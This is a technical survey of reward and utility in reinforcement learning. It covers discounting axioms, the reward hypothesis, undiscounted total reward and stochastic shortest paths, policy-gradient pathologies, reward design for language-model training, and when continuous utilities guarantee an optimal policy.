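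Richard Meyer and, later, Epstein derived similar formulas but concluded that the discount factor g(s, a) is at most 1. They argued that with a larger factor, repeating the same step often enough would produce unbounded utilities. Pitis replies that an agent needn't evaluate sequences that can't occur, such as a chess game that repeats the same opening pawn move every turn. This seems right for environments where the step can't repeat, or is unlikely to repeat often. If the agent can choose to repeat it forever, horizon continuity still rules out a factor above 1.

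A fixed discount factor is still enough to describe optimal behaviour. For any g from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis sets the reward to R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − g × E[U\*(s′)], where U\* is the utility of behaving optimally from then on. The resulting MDP has the same optimal policy as the original preferences and gives it the same value. However, it may rank other policies incorrectly, as it did in the cliff example, so an agent that never finds the best policy could choose the worse of two imperfect ones.

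### Memoryless and additive preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a similar formula with only one axiom beyond those of expected utility. They consider lotteries over finite histories. If h·L means the history h followed by the lottery L, their axiom of memorylessness is

h·L ≽ h·M if and only if L ≽ M

for any L and M that start in the state where h ends. In words, the agent can ignore the past when comparing futures. This is Koopmans's stationarity with chance added. If t is a transition, meaning a single step of a history, the axiom gives u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number.

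For instance, suppose an agent wants to maximize the expected growth of its wealth, and transition t multiplies wealth by f(t). If u is the product of these factors minus 1, then u(t·h) = (f(t) − 1) + f(t) u(h). The reward is f(t) − 1 and the multiplier is f(t), which is above 1 whenever wealth grows.

Plain sums of rewards require a stronger axiom, additivity. It says that if two lotteries contain histories with the same beginning and the same probability, changing that shared beginning doesn't affect which lottery is better, even if the rest of each lottery is different:

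p(h₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(h₁·M) + (1 − p)K if and only if p(h₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(h₂·M) + (1 − p)K

This makes every multiplier equal to 1. An even chance of h or nothing is the same lottery as an even chance of nothing or h. Additivity lets us put t in front of the first item in each, so an even chance of t·h or nothing is exactly as good as an even chance of t or h. Therefore r(t) + m(t) u(h) = r(t) + u(h), and m(t) = 1 unless u(h) is zero for every h.

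A third axiom says that only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not in figure skating. The utility of a finite history is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ gives each state a number, s is the first state and s′ the last. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite history as the limit of the utilities of its finite beginnings. If an agent moves back and forth forever between states with φ = 0 and φ = 1, its rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, so its total alternates between 1 and 0 and has no limit. Even the strongest of these axioms therefore doesn't guarantee that an infinite history has a utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that every policy has a value.

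### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask exactly which preferences satisfy this hypothesis. They assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, and let each transition t have its own discount factor g(t) between 0 and 1.

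Their extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that putting t in front of two lotteries A and B multiplies the difference in their value by g(t). A ranking contains no differences in value, but an agent can express them by comparing lotteries. With g = g(t), the axiom is

1/(1 + g) (t·A) + g/(1 + g) B ~ 1/(1 + g) (t·B) + g/(1 + g) A

If g(t) = 1, for example, this says that the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories t delays.

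The recursive formula takes two steps to derive. First, let A be a history h and B the empty history, whose utility we can set to 0. The two sides of the axiom are equally good, so their expected utilities are equal:

u(t·h)/(1 + g) + 0 = u(t)/(1 + g) + g u(h)/(1 + g)

Second, multiply by 1 + g and call u(t) the reward r(t). The result is

u(t·h) = r(t) + g(t) u(h)

Applying the formula again to a history of two transitions gives u(t₁·t₂) = r(t₁) + g(t₁) r(t₂). With rewards of 3 and 5 and g(t₁) = 0.9, this is 7.5. The preferences also determine the discount factor. If experiencing t once is worth 10 and twice in a row is worth 19, then g(t) must be 0.9.

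Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such discount factors can express a preference over lotteries of finite histories if and only if the preference satisfies the four expected-utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference. The table shows whether five preferences satisfy the axioms, assuming the agent maximizes the expected value of the quantity in the first column.

| What the agent values | Memoryless? | Additive? | Temporal γ-indifference? |
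|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, 0 < g < 1 | Yes | No | Yes, with g(t) = g |
| Undiscounted total | Yes | Yes | Yes, with g(t) = 1 |
| Growth of wealth | Yes | No | No, because g(t) would have to exceed 1 |
| Whether an event ever happens | No | No | Yes, with g(t) = 0 at the event and 1 elsewhere |
| Worst moment | No | No | No |

The fourth row assumes that a single transition reveals the event. The agent receives a reward of 1 at that transition, and the zero discount factor removes all later rewards. Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if g(t) can be any nonnegative number, but their proof requires g(t) to be positive. This example shows that the two axioms differ when g(t) is 0.

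For the last row, suppose each transition has a score, and t's score is 2. Putting t in front of single transitions scoring 3 and 2 makes the worst moment 2 in both cases, so g(t) would have to be 0. But putting t in front of transitions scoring 2 and 1 leaves their worst moments at 2 and 1, so g(t) would have to be 1.

A discounted sum also can't represent goals that link separate choices. Suppose an agent visits two rooms, each with a lamp, and should switch on exactly one. It prefers to leave the second lamp off if it switched on the first, and to switch the second on otherwise. A discount factor can shrink the difference in value between two futures but can't reverse which one is preferred, so no Markov reward expresses this goal.

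The theorem covers finite histories, so Bowling and colleagues use another rule for policies that run forever. One policy ranks at least as high as another if, from some step on, the agent always finds the first policy's distribution over histories at least as good as the second's. This rule doesn't require an infinite sum to exist. However, it leaves some pairs of policies unranked, even if the agent can compare all finite histories, because the policy the agent prefers can keep switching as the histories get longer.

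The rule can also separate policies that lead to the same infinite outcome. If one policy triggers an event with probability 1/2 at each step and another with probability 1/3, both eventually trigger it with probability 1. The first ranks higher because, at every step, it is more likely to have triggered the event already. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the rule as one natural choice among several and suggest that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible axioms.

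### Utilities that depend on the whole history

A sum of rewards can also represent the utility of an agent that satisfies only the four expected-utility axioms, if the rewards may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t after history h as u(h·t) − u(h), where u is the agent's utility, so the rewards add up to the change in utility since the start. If an agent's utility is its lowest score so far, starting from the best possible score of 3, then scores of 3, 1 and 2 produce rewards of 0, −2 and 0.

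This works for any utility, so it doesn't justify discounting or guarantee convergence. The infinite sum exists only if the utility of the history so far approaches a limit as the history grows, which is a condition on u itself.

If the state is enlarged to include the whole history, the axioms of the earlier theorems restrict preferences very little. Memorylessness requires the same ranking of futures after different pasts that lead to the same state. When the state contains the whole past, different pasts never lead to the same state, so the axiom holds automatically. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that, if all policies have values, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. With the enlarged state, this means only that the policy depends on the history, which is trivial.

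The bounds from the previous section can also fail. If an event is worth 1 whenever it first happens, representing this with a fixed discount factor of 0.5 requires a reward of 2ⁿ⁻¹ when the event first happens at step n. Rewards then have no upper limit, so the geometric bound no longer applies.

Often the agent needs to remember only part of the past. In the lamp example, it is enough to add whether the first lamp is on. Pitis merges histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences over future policies, although infinitely many states may remain. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, finds the smallest memory that supports a recursive formula in his framework. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent values any given plan equally after either one, and both conditions still hold after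 any shared next step. By this test, an agent that judges a history by its worst moment needs to remember only its lowest score so far. But Haskell's results are for a finite horizon, so they don't show that the utility of an endless history exists.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also adds a quantity called the stock to the state. According to Abel and Ho, this makes it possible to express goals such as keeping a total within a given range, which a Markov reward on the original state generally can't express.

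### Rejecting an axiom

The expected-utility axioms are also open to challenge. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects that completeness excludes agents for whom some values, such as happiness and justice, are incomparable, and that independence excludes some attitudes to risk that seem reasonable.

Constraints conflict with independence too. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes one expected reward while keeping a second from being negative on average. A history written (1, −1) gives 1 of the first reward and −1 of the second. The agent prefers an even chance of (1, −1) or (0, 1) to the certainty of (1, −1), because the latter breaks the constraint. Mixing each option equally with the certainty of (0, 1) changes the averages to (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Both now satisfy the constraint, so the agent prefers the second option for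 its higher first reward. Under independence, the mixing shouldn't have changed the agent's preference.

Limits on average cost or risk are common in engineering, which could suggest that the axiom is too strong. Bowling and colleagues respond that constrained agents also violate a weaker principle that is harder to give up. Under this principle, the best way to continue after some past shouldn't depend on whether that past was certain or only one of several possibilities. A constrained agent's choice after a coin toss can depend on what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. This objection is strong if the constraint is supposed to describe what the agent values, but weaker if the constraint is a rule that someone else imposes on the agent's average behaviour.

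*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own randomization. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for policies that spread probability over several actions. If independence also applied to the agent's own randomization, a coin toss between two equally good actions would be exactly as good as either of them, and a bonus for tossing the coin would be irrational. The paper combines the narrower axiom with Pitis's recursive formula to derive policies with such a bonus.

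The continuity axiom fails when one objective has absolute priority over another, as in the lexicographic MDPs that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies. Suppose safety comes first and speed only breaks ties. Even the smallest chance of greater safety then outweighs any gain in speed, so no lottery between a safer outcome and a slow, less safe one is exactly as good as a fast, less safe one. No single real-valued reward can represent this preference, with or without discounting.

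## Total reward without discounting

An agent that satisfies the additivity axiom adds up its rewards without discounting. Bounded rewards no longer guarantee that this total exists, so the guarantee has to come from how the environment behaves.

### Gains and losses

As with a single reward stream, the test is to add up gains (rewards above zero) and losses (rewards below zero) separately. For a given policy and starting state s, let V₊(s) be the limit of the expected gains over the first n steps as n grows, and let V₋(s) be the same limit for the size of the losses. The value of the policy is

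V(s) = V₊(s) − V₋(s)

An agent can still compare a value of +∞ or −∞ with any finite value, so the definition fails only when the positive and negative parts are both infinite.

A common way to prevent this is to assume that expected gains are finite for every policy and every starting state. Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* calls this the General Convergence Condition and surveys its consequences. Under this condition, every value is either finite or −∞. Discounted problems with bounded rewards satisfy it if one treats the discount factor as the chance of surviving each step.

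Bertsekas and Yu (2013) point out in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* that conditions of this kind exclude some ordinary route-planning problems. Suppose an electric car uses 2 units of energy going uphill and recovers 2 coming down. If it circles the hill forever, its total gains and total losses are both infinite. Bertsekas and Yu instead follow the expected total after n steps and, if it has no limit, take the highest level to which it keeps returning. Their results also hold with the lowest such level. This gives every policy a value, but the value can be misleading outside their setting of finitely many states. For example, the gambler who doubles the stake after every loss would have a value of 0, despite ending up exactly 1 ahead with probability 1.

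### Problems that end

Total reward is easiest to define if the process ends. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent tries to reach a terminal state at the lowest expected cost, where a cost is a negative reward. Eaton and Zadeh studied the problem in 1962 as the pursuit of a randomly moving target. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave it its present name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, although it already had three other names.

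A policy is proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability 1 from every starting state. Suppose there are n other states and a proper policy depends only on the current state. Then the process has a positive probability of ending within n steps from every state. Let ρ, which is below 1, be the largest probability, over all starting states, that it has not ended by then. The probability that the process has not ended after k blocks of n steps is at most ρᵏ, so the expected number of steps is at most n(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = n/(1 − ρ). With n = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the process lasts at most 30 steps on average. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the expected total gains and expected total losses are each at most 30R.

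Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow improper policies too, as long as at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has a total reward of minus infinity from some starting state. With finitely many actions, these conditions give results almost as strong as those for discounted sums. Some proper policy is optimal. The Bellman equation, which sets each state's value to the highest sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state, has exactly one solution. Value iteration, which starts from a guess and applies this equation repeatedly, converges to that solution.

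A one-state problem from Bertsekas and Yu, restated here in terms of rewards, shows what happens when the conditions fail. At each step, the agent either stays or leaves, and leaving ends the process.

| Reward for each step of staying | Reward for leaving | Best policy | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | Leave at once | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Leave at any time | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | Stay forever | 0 |
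| 0.1 | Any | Stay forever | ∞ |

Only the first row meets the conditions. Its Bellman equation is V = max(V − 0.1, 1), and the only solution is 1. In the third row, the equation is V = max(V, −1). Every number from −1 upwards solves it, so the equation does not determine the true value, 0. Value iteration that starts from −3 moves to −1 and stops there.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis warn that optimal stopping problems have this defect. The agent receives a reward only when it stops, and the improper policy of never stopping has zero cost rather than infinite cost, so their results don't apply.

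These problems don't arise if every policy must end by a fixed step. In *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues (2026) turn problems such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities into undiscounted MDPs. Each step adds a city to the tour, so the process ends when the tour is complete, and value iteration converges to the correct values. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of cities, so in practice they have to approximate the values.

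With infinitely many actions, expected total reward can be unbounded even if every fixed rule eventually ends the process. In a classic example, a blackmailer demands an amount u at every step, where 0 < u ≤ 1. After each payment, the victim refuses all further demands with probability u². Always demanding the same u earns u/u² = 1/u on average, so a smaller demand earns more. Demanding 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on earns an infinite expected total, because the demands have an infinite sum and the victim pays forever with probability 1/2.

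### Rewards of one sign

If no reward is negative, every policy has an expected total reward, although it may be infinite. The same is true if no reward is positive, except that the total may be negative infinity. David Blackwell analysed the first case, known as positive models, in 1967, and Ralph Strauch analysed the second, known as negative models, in 1966. The two kinds of model differ in what an agent can achieve with a stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

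With finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy is optimal, a result that Feinberg credits to Blackwell and Krylov. With infinitely many states, a positive model may have no stationary policy that is close to optimal from every starting state. An example is a game of double or nothing. In round n, the agent can take 2ⁿ − 1 and stop, or toss a fair coin that either ends the game with nothing or moves it to round n + 1. Planning to stop k rounds later has an expected reward of (2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ = 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ, which approaches 2ⁿ as k grows. A stationary policy that never stops gets 0, and one that stops in some round m gets 2ᵐ − 1 when it starts there, which is 1 less than the 2ᵐ the agent could approach by planning to stop later.

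An error of 1 matters little when the best possible value is large. Ornstein proved that in positive models with countably many states, for any chosen percentage, some stationary policy comes within that percentage of the best possible value. In the game, an agent that waits until at least round 10 to stop loses less than 0.1% of that value, whichever round it starts in. Blackwell also proved that if a positive model with countably many states has an optimal policy, it has a stationary one. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) extended this result to more general state spaces, although the stationary policy may not be optimal on a set of starting states that has probability zero.

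In negative models, stationary policies can be much worse than nonstationary ones. Suppose an agent must pay a fee at every step, chosen from 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Paying the same fee forever costs an infinite amount. An agent that halves its fee at every step pays twice the first fee in total, and it can make this as small as it likes by starting low. The best possible value is therefore 0, while every stationary policy has value −∞.

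### Recurrent and transient states

Lee and Ryu allow rewards of both signs and don't require a terminal state. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that V₊ and V₋ are finite for every policy and starting state. Their analysis relies on the distinction between recurrent and transient states in Markov chains. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if an agent that starts there is certain to return, and transient otherwise.

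An agent that reaches a recurrent state is certain to return to it, and so visits it infinitely often. Any positive expected gain per visit would make V₊ infinite, and any positive expected loss per visit would make V₋ infinite. The expected reward in every recurrent state must therefore be zero. Gains and losses that cancel on average still make both V₊ and V₋ infinite, as when a coin toss at every visit gives the agent a reward of 1 or −1.

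This is a severe restriction on processes that never end. For example, it excludes Sam's endless choice between parties and rest, because both policies have infinite total reward. Comparing policies in such problems requires average reward or a direct ranking of reward streams.

Where the assumption holds, all the reward comes from transient states, which the agent visits only finitely often. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities among the transient states, and r the list of expected rewards there. The expected rewards at successive steps are r, Tr, T²r and so on, so

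V = r + Tr + T²r + … = (I − T)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the geometric formula 1/(1 − g). The sum converges because the agent is certain to leave the transient states eventually, which makes the powers of T shrink to zero. Each entry of (I − T)⁻¹ is the expected number of visits to one state after starting in another.

For example, suppose there are two transient states, A and B. From A, the agent stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it returns to A or ends the process with equal probability. Each step in A has a reward of −1 and each step in B a reward of 3. Writing the rows of a matrix one after the other, separated by semicolons,

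T = [1/2, 1/2; 1/2, 0] and (I − T)⁻¹ = [4, 2; 2, 2]

An agent that starts in A therefore makes, on average, four visits to A, counting the first, and two to B. Its value is 4 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 2. From B, the value is 2 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 4. These values satisfy the recursive formula, since −1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 2 and 3 + ½ × 2 = 4.

The chance of escaping from the transient states has the same effect as a discount factor. In the example, the largest eigenvalue of T is about 0.81, so the probability that the process is still running eventually shrinks by about 19% per step. *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation* (2026) makes the same split for MDPs with terminal states, and its formula is well defined without discounting because the corresponding eigenvalue is below 1.

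Lee and Ryu define a counterpart to the effective horizon, the transient half-life of a policy. It is the number of steps after which the probability that the agent is still in a transient state is at most 1/2, wherever it started. In the example, the half-life is four steps. The number of simulated steps that their method needs to estimate a policy's values grows with the cube of the half-life. Unlike the effective horizon of a discounted agent, the half-life depends on the policy, and it can be arbitrarily long if the policy keeps the agent in transient states.

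### Two pathologies

Even when every policy has a finite value, the values can have pathologies that discounting would rule out. Lee and Ryu describe two, which correspond to the third and second rows of the table of staying and leaving.

In the first example, staying gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives a reward of −1. An agent that stays forever has value 0. An agent that leaves with probability p > 0 at each step visits the state 1/p times on average, with an expected reward of −p per visit, so its value is −1. This holds however small p is, because a smaller p only delays the loss. The value jumps from −1 to 0 at p = 0, where the state changes from transient to recurrent.

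With a discount factor of 0.99, by contrast, leaving with probability 0.001 per step would be worth about −0.09, and the value would approach 0 smoothly as p fell. The jump in the undiscounted value is a problem for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's action probabilities in small steps to increase its value. The undiscounted value is −1 for every positive p, so small changes to p don't improve it and can't guide the method towards the best policy.

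The second pathology arises when an agent can either wait, which gives a reward of 0, or collect a reward of 1 and finish. The optimal action value is the total reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. It is 1 for both actions, since the reward of 1 will still be there after waiting. An agent that knows these values exactly and always picks an action with the highest one can therefore wait at every step and receive a total reward of 0.

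This agent's preferences are consistent over time, unlike those of a hyperbolic agent that procrastinates, and no single delay lowers its total reward. Discounting breaks the tie by making waiting worth g instead of 1. A deadline also removes the problem. With ten steps, waiting at the tenth is worth 0, so an agent that hasn't yet collected the reward must do so then. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, state that in general, with a finite horizon, every policy that picks only actions with the highest optimal value is optimal. For infinite horizons, they follow the usual practice and discount.

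Without a discount or a deadline, a policy is optimal if and only if it is both conserving and equalizing, a result Feinberg attributes to Dubins and Savage, and later Hordijk. A conserving policy takes only actions that achieve the highest value. Under an equalizing policy, the expected optimal value of the agent's state after n steps tends to zero as n grows, so the policy leaves no value uncollected. The agent that waits forever is conserving but not equalizing, because the value of its state is always 1.

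### Keeping every action possible

Lee and Ryu restrict the search to policies that give every action a positive probability in every state. Neural network policies usually do this already, because their final step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. All these policies make the same transitions possible, so the same states are recurrent under each of them. The value then changes smoothly with the policy, and the gradient exists.

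Under the natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm, the value provably converges to the highest level that the allowed policies can approach. With a fixed step size, the remaining error after k updates is at most a constant divided by k + 1, and the constant doesn't depend directly on the number of states or actions.

The restriction resolves the second pathology, since an agent that collects the reward with any positive probability per step is certain to collect it eventually. It doesn't resolve the first, because every permitted policy eventually leaves and has value −1, while the best policy overall has value 0. When Lee and Ryu ran their algorithms on an example that combines the two pathologies, the gap to the optimum never closed.

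They prove that no such gap exists if rewards are never negative. In two small grid worlds with a single reward of 1 at the goal, the natural policy gradient approached the true optimum. A second method, which kept every action's probability above a fixed minimum, stopped short of the optimum but got closer when the minimum was lower.

Designers can't always meet this condition by adding a constant to every reward. Doing so is harmless under discounting, but without discounting it changes the problem. If they add 1 to each reward in the first pathology, staying earns 1 per step forever, so its total becomes infinite. The theorems also concern policies stored as a table with separate entries for each state, so they don't yet cover the large neural networks used in practice.

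### Language models and responses that never end

Undiscounted totals have become more important because developers use them to train language models. A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects people's preferences between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as checking the answer to a math problem. Lee and Ryu observe that recent work of both kinds uses a discount factor of 1 and gives a single finite reward at the end of the response. If that reward lies between −R and R, expected gains and expected losses are each at most R, so every policy has a finite value, however long its responses are.

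The total is also defined for a response that never ends: it is 0, because the reward never arrives. The value of a policy is therefore the probability that its response ends, multiplied by the average reward of responses that end.

Whether this is harmless depends on the sign of the rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the model can answer a question correctly 30% of the time. Answering has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and writing forever earns 0, so the best policy is to write forever. This is an optimal stopping problem, which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's theorem excludes. If wrong answers earn 0 instead, answering has an expected reward of 0.3, and an endless response is no better than a wrong one. But stopping later is still as good as stopping now, so the tie in the second pathology remains.

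A response may never end even if the model gives every token a positive probability. The state is the text so far, which never repeats, so without a length limit there are infinitely many states and Lee and Ryu's theorems don't apply directly. Suppose that a model that has written k ≥ 1 tokens stops there with probability 1/(k + 1)². It then writes forever with probability 1/2, so if every finished response earned 1, the expected total reward would be 1/2. If the probability of stopping at each step had a fixed positive minimum, the response would end with probability 1.

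A maximum length also solves the mathematical problem, because it makes the number of states finite, every response ends, and the value varies smoothly with the policy. The designers still have to decide what reward to give a truncated response. If truncation gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1, the model in the example does best by writing until it reaches the limit. If truncation also gets −1, the model does better by answering.

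Another option is to penalize length. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, an endless response has value −∞, which satisfies Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's condition on improper policies but violates Lee and Ryu's assumption that every value is finite. A bonus of 0.001 per token would instead give an endless response a value of +∞, higher than that of any correct answer.

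## Continuity of utility and the existence of a best policy

Suppose a language model gets a total reward of 1 if it finishes its text and 0 if it writes forever. An endless history then has utility 0, while histories that match it for any number of steps and then finish have utility 1. A utility function without such jumps is called continuous, and an agent with a continuous utility function has a best policy under mild conditions.

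A utility function u can assign a number directly to each whole history instead of summing rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses such utilities to generalize AIXI, the universal agent described in the next section, and requires u to be continuous so that a best policy exists.

### Histories with the same beginning

Two histories are close if they agree for a long time. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses the standard distance 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the number of steps before the histories first differ. Histories that agree for exactly ten steps are about 0.001 apart. A sequence of histories converges to a history h if, for every n, all but finitely many of them share h's first n steps.

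A utility u is continuous at a history h if, for every ε > 0, there is a step n such that every history sharing h's first n steps has utility within ε of u(h). The utility is continuous if this is true at every history. A long enough finite beginning of a history then determines its utility to any desired precision.

For an infinite history h, let the ceiling after n steps be the least upper bound on the utilities of all possible continuations, and let the floor be the greatest lower bound. As n grows, the ceiling never rises and the floor never falls. The utility u is upper semicontinuous if the ceiling approaches u(h) for every h, lower semicontinuous if the floor does, and continuous if both do. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) defines upper semicontinuity this way.

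*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the same distinction using an imaginary monitor that watches a history one step at a time. The monitor can eventually refute any false claim that the utility is at least v if the utility is upper semicontinuous, and any false claim that it is at most v if the utility is lower semicontinuous. For example, a server's shortest response time is upper semicontinuous because it can only fall as more responses come in, and its longest response time is lower semicontinuous because it can only rise. The long-run average response time is neither, since later responses can still move it to any value.

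Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous. Two histories that share their first n steps have the same first n rewards, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, their sums differ by at most the total weight of the later steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the sum can be as large as 20, and the first 90 steps determine it to within 0.2. The same argument works for any summable weights. With quadratic weights, the first 99 steps determine the sum to within 0.01.

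Every utility that a program can compute to any desired precision is continuous, a classic result that Yang and colleagues rely on. To approximate u(h), the program has to stop after reading finitely many steps of h, so it gives the same answer for every history that begins with those steps.

### Why a continuous utility has a best policy

Suppose there are finitely many actions and percepts. The space of histories is then compact, which means every infinite sequence of histories has a subsequence that converges to some history. Since only finitely many first steps are possible, infinitely many of the histories must share one of them. Infinitely many of those must also share a second step, and so on. These shared steps make up a history, and taking one member from each successive group gives a subsequence that converges to it.

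Compactness also gives a single horizon that works for every history. For a given ε, call a finite history unsettled if two of its continuations differ in utility by more than ε. Every beginning of an unsettled history is also unsettled. If there were unsettled histories of every length, the argument above would produce an infinite history whose beginnings are all unsettled. But u is continuous at that infinite history, so all continuations of a long enough beginning have utilities within ε/2 of its utility, and hence within ε of each other. This contradicts that beginning being unsettled, so there is an H such that no history of H or more steps is unsettled.

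It follows that u is bounded, because there are finitely many histories of length H and the continuations of each one have utilities at most ε apart. Every policy therefore has a finite expected utility.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that a best policy exists for discounted sums, and Wyeth and Hutter extend the argument to every continuous utility. The argument applies compactness to policies as well as histories. A deterministic policy can act in only finitely many ways during the first n steps. With two actions and two percepts, for example, it specifies an action for one situation at step 1, two at step 2 and four at step 3, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans for the first three steps. Because the number of plans is finite for every n, every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy.

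Let V\* be the least upper bound of the expected utilities of all policies, and take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach V\*. Some subsequence converges to a policy π. For any ε, π agrees for the first H steps with policies whose expected utilities are arbitrarily close to V\*. Policies that agree for H steps give the same probabilities to all histories of length H, so their expected utilities differ by at most ε. The expected utility of π is therefore within ε of V\* for every ε, so it equals V\*. Randomized policies can't do better, because their expected utilities are averages of the expected utilities of deterministic policies.

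The proof allows the environment to depend on the entire past, but it requires a finite set of actions. If an agent can name any positive whole number n at the first step and receive 1 − 1/n, its utility is continuous because it depends only on that step, but no number is best because a larger one always gives more. With infinitely many percepts, a continuous utility can be unbounded and have an infinite expectation. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) uses a condition introduced by Schäl to recover compactness for some models with infinite sets of states and actions. In continuous time, compactness can fail even with two actions.

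### The agent that always waits

In the standard example of a utility with no best policy, Hutter's waiting agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first acting at step t, so it always gains by waiting one step longer. Wyeth and Hutter used this example again in 2025 to show why they require continuity.

Hutter's version starts with an agent that lives for m steps, whose best plan is to act at the last step. As m grows, these plans converge to never acting, which earns 0 even though rewards arbitrarily close to 1 are available. Hutter summarizes this as "Immortal agents are lazy." Wyeth and Hutter's agent is immortal from the start and doesn't discount.

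The utility in this example is continuous at every history except the one in which the agent waits forever. Once the agent acts, nothing later changes the utility. While it waits, the supremum of the utilities still possible stays at 1 and the infimum at 0. Waiting forever has utility 0, which equals the infimum but not the supremum, so the utility is lower semicontinuous but not upper semicontinuous.

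A best policy exists even if u is only upper semicontinuous. The ceiling after n steps depends only on those steps, so it is continuous. As before, there is a sequence of policies that converges to a policy π and whose expected utilities approach V\*. Because the ceiling is continuous and never below u, its expected value under π is at least V\* for every n. As n grows, the ceilings fall to u, so their expected values under π fall to the expected utility of π, which must therefore be at least V\*.

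Discounting makes the utility function in the example continuous because the payoffs then shrink to 0, the utility of waiting forever. Raising the utility of waiting forever to 1 also makes the function continuous, but the best policy is then to wait forever. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but that policy may be undesirable.

### Goals about the whole future

Many natural goals have discontinuous utilities. The table compares six utilities, assuming finite sets of actions and percepts. The second, third and fourth are 1 if the history meets the goal and 0 otherwise. For the long-run average, if a history's running average has no limit, the utility is the limit inferior of that average.

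| Utility | Upper semicontinuous? | Lower semicontinuous? | Best policy in every finite MDP? | Best policy in every environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The button stays unpressed forever | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone eventually presses the button | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The light is on infinitely often | No | No | Yes | No |
| Long-run average reward | No | No | Yes | No |
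| 1 − 1/t for first acting at step t | No | Yes | No | No |

The goal of pressing a button is discontinuous at histories without a press, because a press could always come at the next step. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues note in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019) that finite MDPs still have a best policy for this goal that needs no memory. An MDP with infinitely many states may have no best policy. Suppose that an attempt to press the button at step t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise jams it for good. As in the waiting example, but with probabilities in place of rewards, a later attempt is always better, yet waiting forever fails. Memoryless policies can still come as close to optimal as one likes, by Ornstein's theorem, which *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) states for goals of this kind. For example, a policy that first tries at step 100 succeeds with probability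 0.99.

The goal of having the light on infinitely often is discontinuous at every history. After any finite beginning, the light could stay on forever or off forever, so the highest utility still possible is always 1 and the lowest is always 0. Finite MDPs again have a best policy that needs no memory, but infinite MDPs can be much harder than in the button example.

In an example adapted from Kiefer and colleagues, a lamp needs charging before each flash, and after i steps of charging, an attempt to flash it breaks it for good with probability 2⁻ⁱ. An agent that always charges for the same number of steps is certain to break it eventually. If the agent instead charges for k + 1 steps, then k + 2, and so on, the probability that the lamp ever breaks is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The agent can make that probability as small as it likes but never zero, so there is no best policy. Kiefer and colleagues also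 report that every policy with finite memory has probability 0 of success.

In this example, it is enough to remember the number of steps so far. In 1979, T. P. Hill asked whether that is always enough for a nearly optimal policy. Kiefer and colleagues constructed an MDP in which every policy that uses only the current state and the step count succeeds with probability 0, although other policies succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They also proved that adding one bit of memory to the step count is always enough.

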